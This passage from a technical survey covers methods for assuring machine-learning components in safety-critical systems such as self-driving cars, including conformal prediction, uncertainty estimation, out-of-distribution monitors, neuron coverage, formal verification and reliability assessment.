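A wrapper estimates how likely one answer is to be wrong. Conformal prediction instead outputs a set of answers that contains the right one at a rate the developer chooses, such as 90%. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explains that the method works with any trained model and makes no assumption about the shape of the data's distribution.

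In a common version, the developer runs the model on calibration data and records how poorly it scored the right label in each case, for example as 1 minus the label's score. With 999 cases and a target of 90%, the developer sorts these values and takes the 900th smallest as the threshold. For a new image, the set contains every label whose value is at or below the threshold. An easy image might produce the set "stop sign", and a blurred one "stop sign or no entry".

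If C(X) is the set for a new input X, Y is the right answer and α is the permitted error rate, the guarantee is:

P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α

This probability is an average over all the inputs and calibration datasets that could have occurred, so it doesn't apply separately to each kind of input. For example, suppose 90% of images are taken in dry weather and 10% in rain. If the sets contain the right answer for 95% of the dry-weather images but only 45% of the rainy ones, the overall rate is still 90%.

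The conformal guarantee is also an average over calibration datasets, but a developer has only one. With 99 calibration cases and a target of 90%, roughly a third of developers would get a true rate below 87% or above 93%. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues, 2025) offers a guarantee about the single predictor a developer has. This is more useful in a safety case, which concerns one particular system.

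The wrapper instead guarantees, with the chosen confidence, that a group's true error rate is no higher than the bound for that group. If the tree has a group for rain, the guarantee covers rain separately, but the error rate is still an average over the group, and some images in it may be much harder than others.

Both methods need calibration data that resemble the data in use. Conformal prediction requires the calibration cases and the new case to be exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information, which holds if all are drawn independently from the same conditions. A wrapper's bounds require a representative random sample from the intended scope. Distributional shift can invalidate either guarantee, as *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) notes for conformal methods. Some extensions of conformal prediction allow for shift, but they generally need information about how the data have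 changed. The wrapper's scope check helps only with changes it can detect.

*Conformal Prediction and Uncertainty Wrapper* (Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues, WAISE 2023) compared the two methods. Wrappers gave the most reliable estimates for single answers, a task for which conformal prediction was not designed. For sets of answers, a combination of the two was best at adapting the sets to the difficulty of the input and at keeping to the chosen rate under different conditions. The group that develops wrappers made the comparison, but the results are consistent with what each method is built to do.

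A set can also satisfy the guarantee without being useful. A car that receives "stop sign or speed limit" still has to decide whether to stop. *Can Conformal Prediction Obtain Meaningful Safety Guarantees for ML Models?* examined strong image classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and found that conformal prediction failed to deliver the guarantees that safety-critical applications would need. The paper relates the sets to how often the right label is among a model's highest-scoring labels. If a model ranks the right label far down its list for a few images in every thousand, sets that cover those images must be very large.

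### Bayesian uncertainty

Bayesian neural networks estimate the uncertainty of their own predictions. An ordinary network gives each of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, a single fixed value. A Bayesian neural network instead treats the weights as uncertain and combines the predictions of many plausible versions of the network. The exact calculation is not feasible for a large network, so Phan (2019), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and Uncertainty in Computer Vision*, used an approximation called Monte Carlo dropout. This method runs the same image through the network many times, switching off a different random selection of units each time, and averages the results.

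The spread of the results can be used to separate two kinds of uncertainty. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from a lack of training data, and *aleatoric* uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the input. Both are calculated from entropy, which is zero when the answer is certain and one bit when two answers are equally likely. The entropy of the averaged prediction is the total uncertainty. The average entropy of the individual runs is the aleatoric part, and the remainder is the epistemic part.

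For example, suppose half the runs are certain that an object is a pedestrian and half are certain that it is a post. The averaged prediction is 50:50, so the total uncertainty is one bit. Each run has zero entropy, so all of the uncertainty is epistemic, and more training data should reduce it. If every run gives 50:50, the total is again one bit, but all of it is aleatoric, perhaps because the object is too far away to identify.

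*Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification with Synthetic Data* (Phan, Khan and colleagues, 2019), a WAISE paper, tested whether these estimates rise when conditions get worse. The networks labelled every pixel of a street scene as road, car, tree and so on. Real photographs rarely show the same street at several measured levels of rain, so the researchers used computer-generated scenes. They could add rain, clouds or puddles at different intensities, and they knew each vehicle's distance and how much of it was hidden. They trained one network on 3,000 clean images and compared it with others, measuring accuracy and both kinds of uncertainty at each level.

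The five factors, the uncertainty and the accuracy were correlated as expected. Surprisingly, the estimated aleatoric uncertainty fell when a network had more training data, although in theory more data cannot reduce it. The estimate therefore depends partly on how well the network has learned the task, and collecting more data may still help when the estimate is high.

A correlation is also weaker than the bound a wrapper provides, because it shows that errors become more common as the estimate rises but doesn't give an upper limit on the error rate at any given value. Generated rain may also affect a network differently from real rain. Repeated runs are slow, so Phan's thesis uses a second network, trained to reproduce the estimates in a single run.

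### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Wrappers and conformal prediction can't give a meaningful error rate for an out-of-distribution input, one unlike those the model was trained on. Developers can add a runtime monitor, software that checks the inputs or the model's behaviour while the system is running and raises an alarm when either looks unfamiliar. The system can then slow down, switch to a simpler and better understood algorithm, or hand control to a driver.

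Rob Ashmore and Matthew Hill presented an early method in *Boxing Clever* at WAISE 2018. They scaled every measurement in the training data to between 0 and 1, so all the data fitted inside a box with one dimension per measurement. A new input is suspicious if it falls well outside this box or inside a large region that contains no training data. In a well-known collection of flower measurements, one such region covered more than a quarter of the box, because no flower had long but narrow petals.

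Ashmore and Hill also proposed a check for gradual change. The developer draws nested boxes that contain 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the training data, and a statistical test compares these shares with the shares of recent inputs that fall in the same boxes. If half of the recent inputs fall outside the largest box, where only a fifth should be, conditions have probably changed. In simple trials, the test usually raised no alarm for random samples of the training data, but it did for inputs with randomly chosen values. But the test needs a collection of inputs, so it can't warn about the first unfamiliar object on the road.

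The method needs little computation and is easy to understand, but it assumes that the measurements are unrelated, which is false for the pixels of an image. Later detectors mostly examine the features inside a trained network instead. Some summarise each class by its centre and spread, which is compact but inflexible. Others compare a new input with its nearest neighbours among the training examples, which is more flexible but requires the system to store those examples. To avoid this trade-off, Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues (2026), in *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection*, return to boxes but draw them around the network's features rather than the raw data.

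At WAISE 2023, Romain Xu-Darme and colleagues presented CODE, a detector that looks for patterns that recur in the training images of each class. If a network labels an image as a bird but the patterns typical of birds are missing, the detector gives a low confidence score. It can also show an engineer training images with the same patterns, which makes the score easier to check. CODE doesn't require retraining the network or collecting examples of unfamiliar inputs. A paper on AURORA networks at WAISE 2025 also dealt with detection.

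Detectors have improved considerably on standard tests. Researchers commonly set the alarm threshold so that 95% of familiar objects pass, then measure the share of unfamiliar objects that also pass. On OpenImages, a large public collection of photographs, the SAFE detector reduced this share from 48.3% to 17.7%. But at this threshold, 5% of familiar objects cause false alarms. If one object in 10,000 is unfamiliar, a car would get about 600 false alarms for every correct one, too many to brake for each time.

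A more basic objection to these results is that researchers have to choose the unfamiliar inputs they use to test a detector. A detector may flag every unfamiliar image in the test set and still miss a strange object that a car meets next year. A developer can measure a detector's false alarms but not the share of unfamiliar inputs it catches, so Kläs and colleagues gave such detectors no numerical credit in their stop sign calculation. They still recommended them as a last line of defence. For a GPS check, by contrast, the developer can estimate how often cars cross a border and how often the check would detect this.

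Xu-Darme and colleagues made unfamiliar inputs by altering familiar images by a known amount, so researchers can test whether a detector's confidence falls as the alterations grow. This makes comparisons between detectors fairer and easier to repeat. But people still choose the alterations, and altered images of familiar objects don't represent new kinds of objects, such as a new type of vehicle.

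*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, a large comparison from November 2025, also grades unfamiliar test datasets by their distance from the training data, using CLIP, a model that places similar images close together. Its main measures track how many errors remain as a classifier rejects more of its inputs. These measures are more relevant to safety than whether an input counts as unfamiliar, since a network may handle some unfamiliar images correctly and fail on familiar ones. Such comparisons can help a developer choose a detector for a given degree of shift, but they don't provide the detection rate a safety case needs, because nobody knows which shifts a car will encounter or how often.

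## Testing and proving properties of learned models

Before release, engineers can also test a model or prove that it has certain properties. Both approaches need a specification of what the model should do, which a learned component lacks. In *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, Salay and Czarnecki (2018) estimated the effect of this under ISO 26262 by counting which of the standard's verification and testing methods an engineer could still use, giving more weight to those that the standard strongly recommends. Without a specification, only about half of the methods in each group still apply, even if the engineer understands how the model works. If the model has a specification but is opaque, 97% of the testing methods apply but only 26% of the verification methods, many of which require a person to read and understand the implementation.

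### Properties that engineers can write down

Their remedy, which they brought to WAISE in 2019, is the partial specification. This is a formal condition that the model must meet for every input, although it doesn't settle the right output for each one. Suppose F is a classifier that answers yes or no to the question of whether an image I contains a pedestrian, and g is an operation that moves the content of the image one pixel to the right. The answer should stay the same:

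F(g(I)) = F(I) for all I

A pedestrian classifier should give the same answer when an image is shifted, as long as the shift doesn't move anyone out of the frame. A tester can check this with unlabelled images and without defining what a pedestrian is. But a classifier that always answers "no" also passes, so a partial specification like this can supplement ordinary accuracy tests but not replace them.

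Some plausible conditions are harder to check. An engineer could write that anything with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, suitably connected, is a pedestrian, but nobody can specify a leg in pixels either. Salay and Czarnecki called this the grounding problem and suggested describing bodies with something closer to the image, such as a wire-frame model. The shift condition avoids the problem because it refers only to pixels.

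Partial specifications are also useful outside testing. A developer can choose a type of network that suits the specification, penalise violations during training, or check outputs while the car is driving. For instance, a pedestrian is almost certainly less than eight feet tall, so when the detector's confidence is low, simple hand-written software could treat any object below that height as a pedestrian. This would be far too cautious as a general rule but is reasonable as a fallback.

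*Specifying and Testing k-Safety Properties for Machine-Learning Models* tests conditions that compare several runs of a model. For example, if a bank's model refuses someone a loan, it should also refuse an otherwise identical applicant with a lower income. A tester can check this without knowing whether the first refusal was right.

### Neuron coverage

Even with a property to check, the tester has to decide which inputs to try and when to stop. Code coverage guides these decisions in ordinary software but is almost no help for neural networks. In *DeepXplore* (2017), ten randomly chosen inputs ran all the code in each network examined.

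*DeepXplore* proposed neuron coverage instead, the share of a network's units that at least one test input activates above a chosen threshold. If one image activates 200 of a network's 1,000 units and a second activates 100 others, their combined coverage is 30%. On the ten inputs that ran all the code, neuron coverage was below 34%. Inputs from different classes tended to activate more distinct units than inputs from the same class, so the measure responds to some kinds of variety.

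Researchers hoped that high coverage would show that a test set was sufficient, and that a program could generate good tests by searching for inputs that activate units the existing tests had missed. Abrecht, Akila and colleagues examined these hopes in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage and its Application to Test Generation*, presented at WAISE 2020. The team, from Bosch and the Fraunhofer institute IAIS, ran image recognition experiments on data that included Fashion MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing. They concluded that existing coverage measures do not meet these expectations, and that the link between coverage and safety-relevant qualities remained unclear.

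Four members of the team later showed, in *The Good and the Bad* (Gannamaneni, Akila and colleagues, 2022), that coverage has an upper limit when all the test data come from inside the operational design domain. A tester can exceed that limit only with images the system is not meant to handle. In code coverage, by contrast, a line that no permitted input can reach is usually dead code that an engineer can remove.

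Most other studies also count against coverage as a sign of test quality:

- Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure*, found that test suites with higher coverage detected fewer defects, contained less natural inputs and pushed the network's answers towards particular classes.
- *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models* (2021) separated valid test inputs from invalid ones, which don't resemble anything the network was built for. Across eight networks, three ways of generating tests and four coverage measures, the invalid inputs matched or beat the valid ones on coverage 72% of the time.
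- Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, repeated and extended an earlier comparison. Searching for inputs by coverage was again less effective than following the network's gradients, which indicate how to change an input to cause an error.
- *Bridging the Gap Between Models in RL* (2024) tested a program that had learned to play Super Mario Bros. A better choice of test cases found more failures without producing high neuron coverage.

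This may be because a unit is not very comparable to a line of code. Units work in combination, so activating one once shows little about what the network does when that unit is active alongside others. Several newer measures are therefore based on groups of units. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* (2021) found that older measures responded more to the number of test inputs than to their diversity, and proposed a measure based on how the outputs of a layer's units vary together.

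The new measure has problems of its own. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates one with a single unit. Two tests that produce outputs of +10 and −10 have a variance of 100. Adding two more tests, with outputs of +5 and −5, lowers the variance to 62.5, although the larger suite checks everything the smaller one did. The measure's designers had proposed ignoring any test that doesn't raise the score, but then the result depends on the order of the tests. Kim and colleagues found differences of up to 10.42% from order alone. The score also has no maximum, so testers can't use it to decide when to stop. Kim and colleagues accepted that it could still guide a program that generates tests.

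Coverage can still help testers find gaps. If a whole category of images activates units that no earlier test activated, the earlier tests probably missed something. But high coverage is not evidence that testing is complete, and a safety case should not present it as such.

### Proving a property of tree ensembles

Testing leaves some inputs untried, however well they are chosen, whereas formal verification covers every input in a stated set. *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Formal Verification of Tree Ensembles* (Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani, WAISE 2019) applied formal verification to two types of model made of many decision trees, random forests and gradient boosting machines. A random forest averages the trees' outputs, while a gradient boosting machine adds them up, and each of its trees is trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones.

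Tree ensembles are easier to verify than neural networks because each tree divides the input space into box-shaped regions, one per leaf, and its output is constant within each region. A verifier could therefore check every combination of leaves that some input can reach. VoTE, an earlier tool from the same researchers, did this, but the number of combinations grows very quickly with the number of trees and input variables.

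Their WAISE paper adds a shortcut. For a given region, the verifier calculates a range that is certain to contain the ensemble's output, by combining the lowest and highest values each tree could contribute. There are three possible results:

1. If the whole range meets the requirement, the verifier has proved the property for that region.
2. If the whole range violates the requirement, the property is false.
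3. If the range is too wide to decide, the verifier takes one tree, splits the region along that tree's boundaries and repeats the calculation for each part.

Once every tree has split a part, the output there is exact, so the procedure always reaches an answer if it has enough time.

A small example (not from the paper) shows why splitting helps. A model adds the outputs of two trees, which both take a single input, x. Tree 1 gives 0.4 if x ≤ 0.5 and 0.2 otherwise. Tree 2 gives 0.1 if x ≤ 0.7 and 0.5 otherwise. The task is to prove that the sum is always below 0.8.

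| Region | Highest value from tree 1 | Highest value from tree 2 | Bound on the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| All x | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| x ≤ 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| x > 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

The first bound, 0.9, is too high to complete the proof. But the sum could only reach 0.9 if x were both at most 0.5 and above 0.7, which is impossible. Once the verifier splits at 0.5, the bounds on both sides are below 0.8, and the proof is complete without a split at 0.7. In a large ensemble, skipping such splits can remove most of the work.

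### What the proofs cost and covered

Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani used the method to check robustness. They drew a box around each test sample, containing every input within a set margin of it, and asked whether the model gives the right label throughout the box.

The first task was to predict from position, speed and direction whether two vehicles on curved paths would collide. The models learned from 30,000 simulated cases, and the verifier examined 3,000 more with a margin of 0.05 on inputs scaled mostly from 0 to 1. The second task was to recognise handwritten digits in MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 images with 784 pixels each. The margin was one brightness level per pixel, which a person wouldn't notice. To compare results with the older method, the researchers first restricted the changes to a 5-by-5-pixel window that moved across the image, then allowed changes to the whole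 image at once.

The table gives some of the results for random forests, on an ordinary desktop computer.

| Task | Forest | Test samples proved robust | Older method | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 25 trees, depth 15 | 35.1% | 1,637 s | 2 s |
| Digits, small window | 50 trees, depth 5 | 50.2% | 21,041 s | 91 s |
| Digits, small window | 50 trees, depth 10 | 80.8% | Stopped after 7 hours | 88 s |
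| Digits, whole image | 50 trees, depth 10 | 31.4% | Not tried | 7,636 s |

The gain was smaller for gradient boosting machines on the digits, at most about fourfold. With changes to the whole image, a machine with 50 trees of depth 10 took about six and a half hours, and neither type of model yielded a result with 75 trees of that depth. The time varied greatly between images, and in one of the longer experiments a single image took 34% of the total.

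The verifier also showed that a more accurate model can be less robust, which a developer comparing only accuracy would miss. In the collision task, increasing the depth of a 25-tree forest from 5 to 15 raised its accuracy from 85.7% to 92.9%, but the share of robust samples fell from 65.5% to 35.1%. The researchers suspected that the models had fitted the noiseless training data too closely, and suggested adding noisy examples.

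Törnblom, who also works for the aircraft maker Saab, continued the work with Nadjm-Tehrani. Their 2021 paper, *Scaling up Memory-Efficient Formal Verification Tools for Tree Ensembles*, sets out the VoTE algorithm formally and reports that it is well suited to running on many processors at once. The tool keeps the property being checked separate from the search, so engineers can check requirements other than robustness.

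A proof also depends on the verifier being correct. Devos, Cascioli and Davis found in *Robustness Verification of Multi-Class Tree Ensembles* that a common shortcut, turning a multi-class problem into a series of two-class problems, can give incorrect results. An assessor should therefore ask for evidence about the verification tool as well as its output.

### Larger models

Most perception systems use neural networks, which are harder to verify. In a common type, each unit outputs zero when its input is negative (off) and passes the input on otherwise (on). A verifier can calculate bounds layer by layer and, when they are too loose, split the problem according to whether a unit is on or off. This is the same strategy as for trees, but a network with only 300 such units has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of on and off.

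*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) described model size and the number of inputs as the main limitation of verification methods that give an exact yes or no. Verifiers have improved a great deal. By 2025, the problems in VNN-COMP, an annual competition for these tools, ranged from aircraft collision avoidance networks with 300 units to VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million parameters. The difficulty also depends heavily on how much the input is allowed to change, so there is no single size limit. If the change is tiny, most units can't switch on or off, and the verifier has few separate cases to check. A proof for a large network may therefore cover only a very small region around one image. The largest language models have thousands of times as many parameters as VGG-16.

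### Faulty pixels and reworded requests

Some kinds of change to an input produce so few variants that a computer can test them all, and no proof is needed. One of the WAISE 2025 papers in the volume edited by Törngren and colleagues concerns single-pixel image defects, such as those a faulty camera sensor might cause. A greyscale image of 784 pixels with 256 brightness levels has just under 200,000 variants that differ in one pixel, and a computer can run all of them through a small network. But if every pixel can either stay the same or become one level brighter, there are 2⁷⁸⁴ variants, too many to test, so only a proof can cover them.

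Another paper in the volume is about making language models resist misuse, which includes refusing harmful requests that users have disguised. People can reword a request in endless ways, and there is no agreed numerical distance within which a rewording keeps the same meaning. Engineers therefore can't define a numerical range of inputs and prove that the model refuses every request in it, so they have to rely on training and testing. The tests need to include harmless requests too, since a model that refused everything would get a perfect score for resistance. Even a good result applies only to the kinds of manipulation that the testers tried.

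### From single inputs to a system

Suppose a developer has proved that a network for a self-driving car is robust around each of 10,000 test images. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (Zhao, Banks and colleagues, 2020), presented at the main SAFECOMP conference, argues that such results are not enough to justify a safety claim about the system. Each proof covers only images close to one test image, and the car will encounter images far from all of them. The results also weight every image equally, although some situations are far more common than others.

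Zhao and colleagues proposed to weight errors by the operational profile, which states how likely each input is in actual use. If Op(x) is the probability of input x, the failure probability is the total probability of the inputs that the network gets wrong:

failure probability = Σ Op(x), summed over every x with a wrong output

Nobody can calculate this sum directly, because that would require knowing the right answer for every possible input. In their method, evidence from development, including proofs of robustness, gives the assessor some initial confidence that the failure probability is low. Results from operation then raise or lower that confidence.

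The second step uses conservative Bayesian inference. In ordinary Bayesian analysis, the assessor must state how likely every possible failure probability is, which can lead to unjustified optimism. The conservative version requires only a few statements, such as "I am 90% confident that the failure probability is at most one in 10,000", and then uses the worst distribution consistent with them.

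As an illustration (not from the paper), suppose the assessor starts with that statement and wants to be 95% confident that the failure probability is at most one in 1,000. About 830 tests without a failure are enough, compared with about 3,000 by the usual rule. If the initial confidence is only 50%, the assessor needs about 3,270 tests, so using the development evidence does not reduce the testing required. The benefit depends on strong initial confidence, and turning robustness proofs into a figure such as 90% is the hardest part to justify. The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent and that neither the network nor its conditions of use change.

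Dong and colleagues, including Zhao and Banks, developed a more direct link. Their method divides the possible inputs into small cells, estimates the share of each cell that the model misclassifies, and multiplies this share by the probability that an input in use falls in that cell. The sum over all cells is the probability of misclassifying a random input. For example, suppose 90% of inputs are daylight images, of which the model misclassifies 0.1%, and 10% are images taken at dusk, of which it misclassifies 2%. The overall probability is 0.09% + 0.2% = 0.29%. More than two thirds of the risk comes from dusk images, so the developer should improve the model's performance on those first.

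This approach also estimates the proportion of bad inputs in a cell instead of giving a yes-or-no answer about robustness. A strict proof fails if a cell contains a single bad input, even one the car is extremely unlikely to meet. Dong and colleagues argued that every practical application accepts some risk, so it is enough to show that the proportion is below a threshold. The result is then a statistical estimate and no longer a guarantee for every input. This matters if someone may be deliberately looking for the bad input, because an attacker doesn't choose inputs according to the operational profile.

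The method was tried on standard datasets, simulated underwater vehicles and a physical ground vehicle. It is much harder to apply to images. Dividing the range of each of 784 pixels in half produces 2⁷⁸⁴ cells, so an assessor can examine only a sample. The assessor also has to estimate how often each kind of image will occur in use, and errors in these estimates directly affect the final figure.
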